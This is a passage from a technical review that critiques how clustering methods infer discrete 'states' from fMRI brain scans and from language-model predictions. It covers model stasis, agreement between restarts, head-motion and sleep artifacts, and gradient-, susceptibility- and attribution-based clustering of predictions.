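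$$\text{mean maxFO}=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\max_k \mathrm{FO}_{sk}$$

Here $\mathrm{FO}_{sk}$ is the fractional occupancy of state k in person s. The measure is 1 if nobody ever switches and 1/K if everyone divides their time equally among the states.

Ahrends and colleagues consider two explanations. The data explanation is that people differ from each other more than any one person changes during a scan. The model has a limited number of states and fits best when they capture the largest differences, so the states describe differences between people rather than changes within a scan. The estimation explanation is that the model has too many parameters per state for the available data, and the simplest solution it can support is one without switches.

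To test these explanations, they simulated data in which switching really occurred. Each simulated recording was an equal mixture of two signals. One had a covariance matrix that was fixed for each person but differed between people. The other switched between six covariance matrices that everyone shared. They made all the matrices by randomly perturbing one real person's covariance matrix, and tried ten perturbation sizes for each signal, which gave 100 combinations.

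The model became static when people differed a lot and the states differed little. Raising similarity between people by one standard deviation lowered stasis by 0.53 standard deviations, and raising change within a session by the same amount lowered it by 0.54. Using fewer people or more brain regions increased stasis. All these recordings contained switching, so a static fit is poor evidence that a real brain does not switch.

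They then fitted twelve-state models to real scans of up to 200 people, using five ways of dividing the brain into regions. Mean maxFO ranged from 0.36, for 50 regions derived from the scans themselves, to 0.55, for regions based on anatomy. With the anatomical regions, people spent on average more than half the scan in a single state, compared with 8% if they had split their time equally among the twelve states.

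The real scans supported the estimation explanation more strongly. The number of parameters and the amount of data both clearly affected stasis, while similarity between people had almost no effect after accounting for how the brain was divided. The divisions that made people look most alike produced the most stasis, contrary to what Ahrends and colleagues had predicted. The simulations show that differences between people can cause stasis, but it is less clear how often they do so in real scans.

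The number of parameters grows quickly with the number of regions. For N regions and K states, leaving out the average activity, the number per state is

$$\frac{K(K-1)+(K-1)}{K}+\frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

The first term covers the starting and switching probabilities and is small. The second is the number of entries in the covariance matrix, which is 1,275 for 50 regions and 5,050 for 100. As a rule of thumb, Ahrends and colleagues recommend at least 200 time points, summed over all people, for each parameter in a state. With 240 pictures per person, that comes to more than 1,000 people for 50 regions and about 4,200 for 100.

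The twelve-state model of 2017 had about 3,000 time points per covariance parameter. Clinical studies often have far fewer. Liu and colleagues had about 6, from 143 people with 90 regions and 170 time points each. Lu and colleagues had about 4, from 128 people with 116 regions and 220 time points each. Studies can solve this problem by scanning more people and dividing the brain into fewer regions. *Depression links to unstable resting-state brain dynamics* (2025) had about 1,100, from 696 people with 17 networks and 242 time points each.

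A low ratio makes the comparisons in both clinical studies harder to interpret, although it doesn't prove that a model is static, and both studies did find switching. If patients spend more time in state 3 than healthy people, their brains may enter that state more often, or their connectivity may simply differ throughout the scan in a way that state 3 describes well. Reporting each person's maximum fractional occupancy would help distinguish these explanations. The same problem can arise in a language model, with prompts in place of people, if a cluster describes one kind of prompt from beginning to end.

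Adding states usually lowers mean maxFO, but it is a poor remedy for a high value. More states also give the model more opportunities to switch at random, so a low value doesn't show that the switches are meaningful.

### Agreement between restarts

Repeated fits of a hidden Markov model can disagree even when there is plenty of data, because each fit starts from random values and improves them step by step, and different starts can lead to different results. In *Toward stability of dynamic FC estimates in neuroimaging and electrophysiology*, Alonso and Vidaurre fitted the same twelve-state model 1,000 times to the same scans of 100 people. With 480,000 time points and only 25 networks, they had about 1,500 time points per covariance parameter, well above the recommended 200.

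They matched the states of each pair of fits and measured how closely the two fits agreed on which state was active at each moment, with 1 meaning complete agreement. The scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.99 and averaged 0.59. A paper based on a single fit could therefore report states whose timing differs considerably from those in another fit.

One remedy is to fit the model many times and keep the fit with the lowest free energy. Alonso and Vidaurre repeated this procedure eight times to see whether the selected fits agreed. Some pairs had agreement scores of 0.93, but others were below 0.7, so quite different solutions can fit almost equally well. The procedure is also slow, taking about 66 hours for 500 fits at about eight minutes each.

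The other remedy collects the states from every run, groups those that tend to be active at the same times, and averages each group into a new state. With 50 runs, the combined results agreed at more than 0.84, while the best-fit method needed over 500 runs to reach that level. More runs brought little improvement beyond 0.89. But averaging makes almost any noisy result more repeatable, so this agreement is weak evidence that the brain has such states. The analyst must also choose how many groups to form, and Alonso and Vidaurre used twelve again.

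Which remedy worked better depended on the data. The same paper also analysed magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of active neurons, from ten people. Single fits with six states agreed at 0.65 on average, and keeping the best of about 50 raised this to 0.87. The combined method did slightly worse on average than keeping the best fit, and its results varied more.

K-means can be far more stable. Schilling and colleagues ran it ten times, each time keeping the best of ten random starts. The ten clusterings had a mutual information above 0.99, on a scale where 1 means identical. With roughly two million pictures and only four clusters, this agreement isn't surprising. The score means their results don't depend on a lucky start, but, as with Hennig's rectangle, it is not evidence of separate groups.

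### Agreement between samples and between methods

A new group of people provides a stronger test, because patterns that arose by chance in one group are unlikely to reappear in another. Alonso and Vidaurre repeated the MEG analysis on ten other people. Every state had a close match in the new sample with the best-fit method, but one state had almost no match with the combined method. Haudry and colleagues found the same four states as an earlier study, but the two samples were not independent because the earlier study had used the first round of scans from the same participants.

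Larger samples should help too. *Discovering dynamic brain networks from big data in rest and task* (Vidaurre, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2018) adapts the fitting procedure to handle thousands of people and describes the resulting networks as very reproducible. Reproducible states can be useful for comparing groups of people, but they need not be separate, because an algorithm will divide two large samples from the same continuous distribution in the same places. Testing whether the states are separate still requires a comparison with a null model.

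When methods that make different assumptions agree, the result is less likely to be an artifact of one algorithm. Torabi and colleagues ran seven methods on the same scans of 395 people. Five of the methods, including k-means on sliding windows and a hidden Markov model, use states, and the researchers fixed the number of states at twelve for all five. The other two follow connectivity without sorting it into states. The rank correlation between two methods' results averaged 0.38. Estimated connectivity varied about as much between methods as it did over time within a scan (the ratio of the two variances was 0.95).

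Some of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods do not all measure the same thing. Two start from which regions are active together at a single moment, while others start from correlations over time. The seven methods formed three families, with more similar results within families than between them. K-means on windows was in the same family as two hidden Markov models, but one of those models took the k-means output as its input, which partly accounts for their similarity. The other model used the original signals, so it provides a more independent comparison. Its spatial patterns were similar to those of the rest of its family, but their timing matched less closely.

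This disagreement about timing is a problem for the idea of distinct states. If the brain jumped between states that were far apart, methods that recovered the same patterns should also agree fairly well on when the jumps happened. If brain activity varies along a continuum, the boundaries between states are arbitrary, and a small difference between methods can move many time points across them. Noise could have the same effect on states that are real but overlap, so the disagreement does not rule out such states.

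Few studies would reveal such a disagreement. Only four of the 62 that Torabi and colleagues reviewed used more than one method. Liu and colleagues checked their hidden Markov model with sliding windows and k-means, but they again set the number of states, K, to five, so the check could not show whether the second method would have found five states. *The Comet Toolbox* (2026) supports a more demanding approach, multiverse analysis, in which researchers run many reasonable combinations of choices and report how much the results vary. Multiverse analyses of brain states should include K among those choices.

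## Head motion and drowsiness mistaken for brain states

Brain states that reappear in new samples and under different algorithms can still come from something other than thinking. People in every sample move their heads, which distorts the recording, and get drowsy, which changes brain activity itself. Both change the measured connectivity.

### How a small movement changes the signal

An fMRI scanner divides space into a fixed grid of boxes, or voxels, often 3 mm wide, and records one brightness value per voxel in every image. When the head moves, the grid stays still, so some voxels now contain different tissue. Maknojia, Churchill and colleagues (2019), in *Resting State fMRI*, put the blood-oxygen signal at a few percent or less, so a slight change in a voxel's tissue can alter its brightness by as much. For example, if a 3 mm voxel lies beside tissue that is 30% brighter, moving that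 tissue 0.1 mm into the voxel replaces one thirtieth of its contents and makes it 1% brighter.

Analysts begin by realigning the images so that each part of the brain stays in the same place. This doesn't correct changes in the tissue's brightness. The scanner images the brain in slices. It excites each slice with a radio pulse, and the tissue then takes time to recover. If a nod moves tissue into a neighbouring slice, the next pulse reaches it earlier or later than usual, so the tissue looks darker or brighter. According to Maknojia and colleagues, this change can be about as large as the blood-oxygen signal and takes several images to fade.

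Averaging within a region does not reliably remove motion errors, because the skull moves as one piece and the errors in neighboring voxels are related. A person lying down pivots at the back of the head or the base of the neck, so the typical movement is a nod, which shifts the front of the brain more than the back. *Quality control in functional MRI studies with MRIQC and fMRIPrep* describes parallel stripes that appear across the whole brain when a person nods in a scanner that collects slices in alternating order. *Are Movement Artifacts in Magnetic Resonance Imaging a Real Problem?* cites work that mapped isolated movement artifacts and found patterns resembling the default mode network. A state's resemblance to a known brain network is therefore weak evidence that the state reflects neural activity.

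### From a twitch to a cluster

Suppose two regions have a true correlation r, and a twitch adds a spike to a single image. The spike has height $a_j$ in one region and $a_k$ in the other, in standard deviations of the normal signal. In a window of n images, the measured correlation becomes roughly

$$r'=\frac{r+s\,a_ja_k}{\sqrt{(1+s\,a_j^2)(1+s\,a_k^2)}},\qquad s=\frac1n\left(1-\frac1n\right)$$

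If the regions are unrelated and the spike is five standard deviations high in both, the correlation in a 22-image window rises from 0 to 0.52. Over a five-minute scan of 150 images, the same spike raises it to only 0.14. A spike in just one of two correlated regions can also lower their correlation, for example from 0.5 to 0.35 in the 22-image window.

A window that slides forward one image at a time contains the twitch at 22 successive positions. K-means then receives 22 similarly distorted windows in a row, which look like a state lasting most of a minute. Since nodding affects similar regions in different people, their distorted windows could fall into the same cluster. That cluster would recur within people and in new samples, as a real brain state should. It is unclear how many published states arose this way, but a twitch could produce such a cluster under ordinary conditions.

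### The discovery in ordinary connectivity

Researchers studied functional connectivity for 16 years before anyone examined how motion affects it, according to *Benchmarking confound regression strategies for the control of motion artifact* (2016). Three groups then reported the problem independently in early 2012.

A group led by Steve Petersen at Washington University in St. Louis had earlier found that short-range connections weaken and long-range ones strengthen as children grow up. But children also move more than adults, and when the group later analysed only people who had kept very still, the children's connectivity looked fairly similar to the adults'. Power, Barnes and colleagues (2012) explained the difference in *Spurious but systematic correlations in functional connectivity MRI networks*. Movement lowers many long-distance correlations and raises many short-distance ones, even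 after realignment and regression on the motion estimates. "My favorite result of the last five years is an artifact," Petersen said in The Transmitter's *Movement during brain scans may lead to spurious patterns*. He added that movement of a third of a millimetre was enough to cause problems and that scanning more people would not help. A larger sample reduces random error, but movement biases the correlations in the same direction in every child who moves.

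Van Dijk, Sabuncu and Buckner (2012), in *The influence of head motion on intrinsic functional connectivity MRI*, sorted 1,000 young adults into ten groups by how much they moved. The fifth and sixth groups averaged 0.044 and 0.048 mm of movement between images, and the difference in connectivity between the two groups resembled the default mode network.

Much of the difference in that comparison is probably due to chance. Across all 1,000 people, motion correlated with connectivity in the default mode network at −0.18. At that rate, a gap of 0.004 mm should shift average connectivity by about 0.03 standard deviations, whereas the difference between two groups of 100 has a standard error of about 0.14. The overall correlation is much more reliable, since chance would rarely produce a value beyond ±0.06 in a sample this large. Motion accounts for only about 3% of the variation in connectivity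 between people, but that could still bias a study whose patients move more than its controls.

People who fidget may also have different brains, and a comparison between people cannot rule this out. The stronger evidence is that measured connectivity changes when researchers remove the images corrupted by head motion from the same scans. The Transmitter reports that this correction made long-range connections appear stronger and short-range ones weaker, especially in children.

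### What motion does to time-varying connectivity

*Evaluation of confound regression strategies for the mitigation of micromovement artifact* (Lydon-Staley, Ciric and colleagues, 2019) tested 12 ways of cleaning the data before a sliding-window analysis. The researchers used six-minute scans of 393 people aged 8 to 22, with 60-second windows. They had already excluded 88 people for moving too much, and the rest moved by 0.07 mm between images on average.

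The effect of motion that remained after cleaning depended on the measure. For each connection, they calculated how much its strength varied across windows and correlated this with how much people moved. The typical absolute correlation was 0.04 to 0.05, whichever cleaning method they used. Chance alone would give about 0.03 with 393 people, so little of the motion effect was left. More remained in modularity, which is high when the brain's regions divide cleanly into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between. Its correlation with motion ranged from −0.15 after the best cleaning to −0.50 after the worst, when motion accounted for a quarter of the variance in modularity between people.

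How well a method worked could also depend on the measure. After regression on 24 motion terms, no region's rate of switching between groups was significantly related to motion, but the method was among the worst for modularity. Lydon-Staley and colleagues did not cluster the windows into states, so a study that does would need its own check for motion effects.

Motion doesn't always visibly affect connectivity. In *Dynamic BOLD functional connectivity in humans and its electrophysiological correlates*, neither motion nor heartbeat correlated with the changes in windowed connectivity, and breathing did so for only a tiny fraction of connections.

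### What each remedy removes

Realignment gives six numbers for each image, three for shifts and three for rotations. In motion regression, the analyst fits each region's signal as a weighted sum of these numbers and keeps the remainder. The 24-term version adds the six rates of change and the squares of all twelve terms. Regression handles the slow recovery after a nod poorly, because the signal stays disturbed after the head stops moving.

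Many analysts also regress out the global signal, the average over the whole brain. This removes changes that occur everywhere at once, including much of the effect of movement and breathing. Lydon-Staley and colleagues found that methods with this step were the most consistently effective. The step is controversial because it may also remove neural activity. In ordinary connectivity, it also leaves some of the difference between short and long connections.

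Dropping bad frames is more direct. The software deletes images in which a head movement coincides with a sudden spike or dip in the signal. Petersen's group lost up to 25% of its data this way. Laumann and colleagues consider it the best defence for static connectivity when combined with a reduction of the global signal. Sliding-window studies often avoid it because it interrupts the time series and leaves windows with unequal numbers of images. Windows with fewer images have more sampling error, so a restless person's connectivity would seem to vary more. Many studies, including Allen and colleagues', instead use despiking, which replaces outlying values in individual voxels with values interpolated from their neighbours in time.

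An analyst can also include each person's average motion as a covariate when comparing groups, which adjusts for differences between people that grow in proportion to motion. But this happens after the clustering, so a cluster produced by head motion remains among the states.

Short windows can contain motion effects even after careful regression, as the title of *Sliding windows analysis can undo the effects of preprocessing* (Lindquist, 2024) suggests. A regression over the whole scan estimates one weight for each motion term, but the effect of a movement depends partly on the head's position at the time. Suppose the correct weight is 3 in the first half of a scan and 1 in the second. The regression estimates a weight of about 2, which leaves about +1 times the motion term in the first half and −1 times the motion term in the second. These errors cancel over the whole scan, but every window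 still contains motion effects.

Laumann and colleagues found that only 32% of the studies they surveyed dropped bad frames and 24% used motion as a covariate. Most of these studies measured patients, who often move more than healthy people.

### Clusters that follow sleep

A person who lies perfectly still may be falling asleep. Laumann and colleagues cite evidence that a third of supposedly awake people enter the first stage of sleep within three minutes if their eyes are closed. Participants had their eyes closed in 46% of the surveyed studies, and another 29% did not specify whether eyes were open or closed. Only 8% monitored arousal during the scan.

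In *On wakefulness fluctuations as a source of BOLD functional connectivity dynamics*, Haimovici and colleagues tested how far sleep could explain the clusters. They scanned 58 people for 52 minutes in the evening and let them fall asleep. Scalp electrodes recorded an electroencephalogram (EEG), which an expert used to score each person's sleep stages. The researchers cut the scans into separate windows of 50 images, or 104 seconds, and calculated the correlations between 116 brain regions in each window. They then grouped the windows with k-means, without using the sleep scores.

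They set K to four to match wakefulness and the three stages of non-REM sleep, from light (N1) to deep (N3). Each cluster matched one stage in its average connectivity, its EEG spectrum, and how common it was at different times in the session.

Two clusters, for wakefulness and sleep, agreed with the EEG about 75% of the time. K-means tends to divide data about evenly, so Haimovici and colleagues put chance at 50%. Participants slept for 52% of the session, so a rule that always answered "asleep" would score 52%. In nine patients with narcolepsy, five clusters agreed with the EEG 49% of the time, against a chance level of 20%. A rule that always answered "awake" would score about 28% in these patients.

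With only the first seven minutes of each scan, the clusters distinguished wakefulness from light sleep with about 80% accuracy in samples of 50 people. This figure is harder to judge because people are mostly awake early in a scan, so always answering "awake" would also be correct more than half the time.

In a comparison group of 16 people who stayed awake throughout, k-means still divided the windows into two clusters, but agreement with the EEG fell to about 50% and neither cluster became more common over time. The clusters therefore track sleep only when people actually sleep. The researchers also looked for drowsiness in 908 people from 18 scanning centres, without EEG, and found that the "wakeful" cluster became rarer during the scan. This is much weaker evidence, because they had labelled a cluster "wakeful" if it was more common at the start than at the end.

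The clusters in the main experiment reflect a real property of the brain, wakefulness, rather than kinds of thought. They don't show that the brain has exactly four states, since the researchers chose that number in advance. Haimovici and colleagues expect that finer clustering could reveal other states, some perhaps related to thinking.

Clinical researchers could easily mistake sleep for an effect of illness. In one study of schizophrenia, patients differed from healthy people in a state that became more common as the scan went on, and Haimovici and colleagues suggest that the patients may simply have slept more. Sleep could also explain differences in how fast people switch between states, because *Functional connectivity dynamics slow with descent from wakefulness to sleep* found that connectivity changes more slowly in sleep. Asking participants whether they slept is unreliable, because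 about a quarter of people woken from N2, the middle stage of non-REM sleep, say they were awake.

### Artifacts and unintended variables

A twitch produces a measurement artifact, because it changes the recorded connectivity but may not change the connectivity in the brain. Researchers can prevent the movement or remove its effect from the data. Drowsiness is a real but unintended variable, so removing its effect would discard a true observation about the brain, and one that sleep researchers want to measure. It is better to record arousal separately and compare windows with the same level of it. Similarly, a cluster in a language model that follows token position or prompt format may reflect real processing without being the regime the analyst was looking for.

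Head motion and drowsiness are hard to separate in a scanner because drowsiness changes breathing, heart rate and head movement, all of which affect the global signal. Laumann and colleagues cite a study in which removing the global signal was the most effective way to eliminate differences in connectivity between drowsy and alert people. An analyst who removes it to correct for motion may therefore also remove the effects of arousal without meaning to. Haimovici and colleagues did not remove the global signal, and they warn that doing so could interfere with their results.

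An analyst with recordings of both motion and EEG can repeat the clustering using only windows in which people were still and awake. If a state disappears, movement or drowsiness probably produced it. If it remains, the analyst still has to compare it with a stationary null model.

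## Clustering single predictions by activation, gradient, susceptibility and attribution

The text a language model reads can strongly shape how its predictions cluster. Two prompts about chemistry contain similar words, so their activations may be close together even if the model recalls one answer and guesses the other. An analyst who wants to group predictions by how the model made them therefore has to choose carefully what to record. Gradients, susceptibilities and attributions depend more directly than activations on what the parts of the model contribute to a prediction.

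### Peaks in raw activations

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024) compares two ways of improving a model's answers. Few-shot learning puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the question, while fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training. Doimo, Serra and colleagues used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. For each question they took the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model outputs A, B, C or D, and clustered these activations separately at every layer.

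Their algorithm looks for places where points are unusually dense. It estimates the density around point i as

$$\rho_i=\frac{k}{N V_i}$$

where N is the number of points and $V_i$ is the volume of a ball that just reaches the kth nearest neighbour, with k = 16. Each local peak in density is a candidate cluster. The algorithm merges two peaks unless a significance test finds that they are denser than the saddle, the highest pass between them. With 16 neighbours, a density estimate is uncertain by about 1/√16, or 25%, so a peak has to be roughly twice as dense as the saddle to survive.

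The analyst sets the strictness of this test rather than the number of clusters, K. The even line from the first section has no real peaks, so this method could return a single cluster for it, whereas k-means with K = 4 would still return four. Some chance peaks will pass the test, because Doimo and colleagues used a threshold of 1.6 standard errors, which noise exceeds about 5% of the time even in a single comparison. But with five examples in the prompt, the clusters stayed fairly stable as Doimo and colleagues varied the threshold from 0 to 4, which is good evidence of separate groups.

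In the early layers, those groups follow subject matter. With five examples in the prompt, the clusters in Llama 3 8B reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.82 with the 57 subjects (1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement). Without examples, the index stayed below 0.27. Of the 77 clusters at layer 4, 75 each drew more than 80% of their points from one subject, and clusters for related subjects, such as mathematics and physics, lay close together.

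But part of this match may come from repeated text. MMLU supplies exactly five examples per subject, so all five-shot astronomy prompts contain the same five examples, in varying order, and share much of their wording whatever the final question is. Putting a chemistry question after the astronomy examples and seeing which cluster it falls in would help test this.

The number of clusters in Llama 3 8B fell from 60–70 to 10–20 halfway through the network. In the later layers of the fine-tuned models, four or five large clusters held most of the questions, and most of these clusters had one dominant answer letter. A cluster of "B" answers could contain recalled facts, worked calculations and guesses, so it describes the model's output better than the processing that produced it.

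Comparing few-shot prompting with fine-tuning is more informative about processing. The two versions of Llama 3 8B had similar accuracy, but the index of agreement between the late clusters and the answer letters was about 0.25 after fine-tuning and below 0.05 with few-shot prompts. Models with similar accuracy can therefore have quite different internal structure. In Llama 3 70B the gap nearly closed, with an index of about 0.45 after fine-tuning and 0.35 to 0.40 with few-shot prompts. The researchers knew in advance which version was which, so the clustering did not discover this difference.

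### Gradients and the search for single skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to group predictions by the skill behind them. They proposed that a model's abilities come in units called quanta, such as a stored fact or a simple algorithm, which a model either has or lacks entirely. Models would learn the most frequently useful quanta first. Average performance would then improve smoothly with scale because larger models acquire more of the rare quanta, even if each one appears suddenly.

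Their method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients, starts from the loss, which is the penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. The gradient lists how the loss on one prediction would change if each weight in the model changed slightly. If two predictions rely on the same part of the model, their gradients should point in similar directions. For a context $x_i$ followed by token $y_i$, the method computes

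$$g_i=\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad c_{ij}=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert},\qquad s_{ij}=1-\frac{\arccos c_{ij}}{\pi}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $c_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of two gradients and $s_{ij}$ converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. Gradients at right angles score 0.5. Spectral clustering then treats the predictions as a network whose links have these strengths, and looks for sets of predictions with strong links inside and weak links between them.

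Michaud and colleagues applied this to 10,000 tokens, using the smallest of the models they studied from Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. They kept only tokens that the model predicted with a probability above about 90%, since a model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it. They set K to 400 by hand and tried many other values, because nothing indicated which was right.

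Many of the clusters make sense. One contains predictions that continue a numerical sequence, where the next number differs from case to case. In a second model, trained on children's stories, one cluster contains commas after phrases like "a few moments later". But within most clusters, the predictions are of the same token, so the method may group predictions by output more than by skill.

There is a mathematical reason to suspect this. Let h be the model's final vector after normalisation, $u_v$ the output vector for token v, and $p_v$ the probability of that token. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is

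$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\sum_v p_v u_v-u_y=(1-p_y)(\bar u-u_y)$$

where $\bar u$ is the average output vector of all the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Every gradient earlier in the network is calculated by working backwards from this one. Two predictions of a comma share the same $u_y$, so their gradients start out similar however the model arrived at the comma. Michaud and colleagues left out the gradients of the input and output word tables, partly because these may reflect the text more than the computation, but $u_y$ still influences all the gradients that remain.

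Language models often predict a token by finding an earlier occurrence of the same phrase and repeating what came next. This copying is one skill with many possible outputs, so a method that groups predictions by skill should put these predictions together. Michaud and colleagues removed the copying examples they could identify, both because early experiments had trouble grouping them and because they were so common that they might have crowded out other skills.

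The method also assigns each token to one cluster, which assumes that one quantum drives each prediction. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene, and they think the assumption is probably unrealistic. Their own data are evidence against it, because the loss on most individual tokens fell at several points as model size increased, which in their theory means that several quanta contribute. Even completing "Astrid Lindgren was born in" may require one skill to expect a place and another to retrieve the right country.

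They tested the method on an artificial task where the correct grouping was known. Each input selected one of 500 subtasks, and each subtask asked whether three particular bits of a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different subtasks, so the method detects differences in computation under controlled conditions. The cluster sizes were less accurate. Subtask frequency fell with rank as a power law with exponent −1.4, but the cluster sizes gave an exponent of about −1.1.

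For the language model, the theory predicted an exponent of −1.08 and the clusters gave −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the agreement only weakly supports the theory. Spectral clustering, like k-means, always returns K clusters, and they did not compare their clusters with those from data containing no discrete skills.

### Susceptibilities and 510 clusters

*Towards Spectroscopy* measures how parts of a model respond to a particular prediction. It begins with the trained weights and lets them wander at random, in a process that favours weights with low loss and keeps them near their starting point. The susceptibility of a component C, such as an attention head, to token y in context x is

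$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\;\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big]$$

Here $\phi_C$ is the change in overall loss when only component C moves, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this token, and L is the average loss over all tokens. The susceptibility is far from zero when disturbing the component has an unusually large or small effect on this prediction. It can also be interpreted as the component's response to making this token in this context slightly more common in the training data.

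The main analysis uses the 14-million-parameter model Pythia-14M and 780,000 tokens drawn equally from 13 sources, including web pages, code, emails and legal documents. The researchers represented each token as a vector of 32 susceptibilities, one per model component. Before clustering, they subtracted each vector's mean to remove a response shared by all tokens. The direction of greatest variation accounted for 71% of the variance.

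The algorithm links each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and looks for sets with low conductance, which is the share of a set's links that lead outside it:

$$\mathrm{Cond}(S)=\frac{w(S,\bar S)}{\min\big(\mathrm{vol}(S),\mathrm{vol}(\bar S)\big)}$$

The numerator is the total strength of the links between the tokens in set S and all other tokens, and vol(S) is the sum of the strengths of all links at each token in S. The algorithm takes a random walk from a random token, occasionally jumping back to the start, then ranks the other tokens by how often the walk visits them. It cuts this ranking where conductance is lowest. If the resulting set includes more than 99% of the tokens reached, the algorithm discards those tokens as part of the dense main body. If the set has fewer than 20 tokens, it discards the starting token. Otherwise it keeps the set as a cluster, then starts again from a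 token it has not yet dealt with.

The count of 510 clusters therefore depends on these limits and on the number of neighbours, although the researchers report that reasonable variations made little difference. The clusters hold 976 tokens on average, so they cover at most 64% of the data. Leaving tokens unassigned is sensible, since some predictions may not belong to a distinct group, but it means the clusters are not a complete list of what the model does.

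The clusters mostly contain grammar, mathematics, code, page formatting and fixed phrases such as "United States". Some clusters separate identical tokens by their role. Asterisks for multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, and most opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. Other clusters join different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. The researchers checked 30 random examples from each of twelve clusters, and in seven of them more than 90% of the examples fitted the cluster's theme.

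This is an improvement on grouping by output alone. It doesn't establish that the clusters are ways of processing, because a grammar book also distinguishes opening from closing quotation marks. The theory in *Towards Spectroscopy* makes the link to text explicit. It breaks down the patterns that relate contexts to next tokens into components called modes. For example, a full stop may precede either a capitalised word or a new line, and one mode captures the contrast between these two cases. A susceptibility vector is then

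$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi$$

The weights $s_{\alpha\beta}$ depend only on the text, while the responses $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ also depend on the model. The last term is a constant that makes the average zero. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons get similar susceptibilities, and differences to which the model is insensitive do not show up in the susceptibilities. The clusters are therefore best understood as patterns in text that the model responds to.

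Susceptibilities are therefore less suitable for separating recall from guessing. If an invented Swedish name replaces Lindgren's, a country still follows "was born in" for much the same textual reason. The two predictions would probably have similar susceptibilities unless the model responded strongly to the difference between the names.

The closest thing to a null test is a comparison with random sets of tokens. Random sets have a conductance of about 1, and the 510 clusters had much lower values, even with susceptibilities from larger models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But random sets are too easy to beat. Suppose points lie evenly along a line and each has links of equal strength to the 22 points on either side. A run of 976 neighbouring points has 506 links across its two ends and a volume of 44 × 976, so its conductance is

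$$\frac{506}{42{,}944}\approx 0.012$$

This value is extremely low even though the line has no groups. The algorithm would probably discard such a line as one main body, but the comparison with random sets would not reveal the problem. In 32 dimensions, more points lie near the edge of any set, so the value would be higher. A better null test would run the whole algorithm on a structureless cloud with the same dimensions and correlations.

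The clusters persist in larger models, so they are not quirks of Pythia-14M. But all the models read the same text, so clusters of textual patterns should persist too. Clustering the larger models directly gave between 241 and 358 clusters. The researchers suggest that noisier measurements or more varied responses may have made the groups less distinct.

Another control tested whether the measurement needs the model's loss landscape. The researchers replaced the loss-guided sampling of weights with random noise around the trained weights and still found 288 clusters. These were smaller, contained less varied tokens and did not separate opening from closing quotation marks, so the guided sampling adds information. About half of the original 510 clusters also match features from sparse autoencoders, a different way to break down a model's activity.

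### Meaning and attribution together

The methods described so far compare predictions from different texts. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and clusters the different answers a model could give to it. This has the major advantage of removing differences between prompts. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B generated 500 distinct answers of at most 20 tokens to each of 300 ambiguous questions.

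They describe every answer in two ways. A separate language model supplies a vector for its meaning. The other vector describes which internal features of the prompt favour the answer. To get these features, Cho and colleagues use transcoders, networks trained to imitate a model's feed-forward steps with a small number of active features. The attribution of feature j to answer n is

$$a_n[j]=\frac1{T_n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_n}h_j\,\frac{\partial\tilde\ell_{t}}{\partial h_j}$$

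where $h_j$ is the feature's strength, $T_n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\tilde\ell_t$ is the model's raw score, or logit, for the answer's tth token minus the average over the vocabulary. It estimates how much the feature raises the score of the answer's tokens.

The clustering then minimises

$$\mathcal L=H(C)+\beta\big[\gamma D^{(e)}+(1-\gamma)D^{(a)}\big]$$

The rate H(C) is the entropy of the cluster assignments and rises with the number of clusters. The distortions $D^{(e)}$ and $D^{(a)}$ measure how far answers lie from their cluster centres in meaning and in attribution. γ sets the relative weight of the two distortions, and β sets how much distortion must fall to justify an extra cluster. The algorithm starts with one cluster, splits it when this reduces distortion enough to justify the added entropy, and removes clusters that don't meet the same test.

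K emerges from this procedure, but β largely controls it. Consider once more an even line, now with variance S, and a squared-distance penalty with weight β. K equal pieces have entropy ln K and distortion S/K², so the objective is

$$\ln K+\frac{\beta S}{K^2}$$

which is lowest near K = √(2βS). With βS = 8 the algorithm should settle on four clusters, and quadrupling β would double the number. In one of the paper's examples, raising β from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 1 gave three, five and nine clusters. These are different levels of detail, and no comparison with a null model indicates that any of them is the right one.

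In that example, the model was asked who sang "If god was one of us" and invented a wide range of singers. At the coarsest level, the three clusters separated solo artists, bands with extra description, and answers that didn't put the song title in bold. The singers' names varied widely within each cluster. If all these answers were guesses, the largest differences left between them may have been in style.

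Cho and colleagues compared their clusters with those from k-means on meaning alone and on attributions alone, matching the entropy as closely as possible. The joint method had the lowest weighted distortion in 94% of settings, but this comparison favours it because it minimises that distortion directly and k-means does not. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, its attribution distortion was 9.15, against 29.48 for k-means on attributions alone. Taking meaning into account cannot explain a better fit to attributions. The difference probably arises because the joint method uses absolute distances for attributions, as the score does, while k-means uses squared distances.

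The two distortions also have very different scales. Going from a single cluster to the solution at β = 1 and γ = 0.5 lowered the distortion in meaning from 0.26 to 0.18 and the distortion in attribution from 18.85 to 9.15. Since γ = 0.5 weights the two equally, meaning contributed less than 1% of the total improvement. This setting is therefore close to clustering by attribution alone, which may be why style mattered more than the singer's name.

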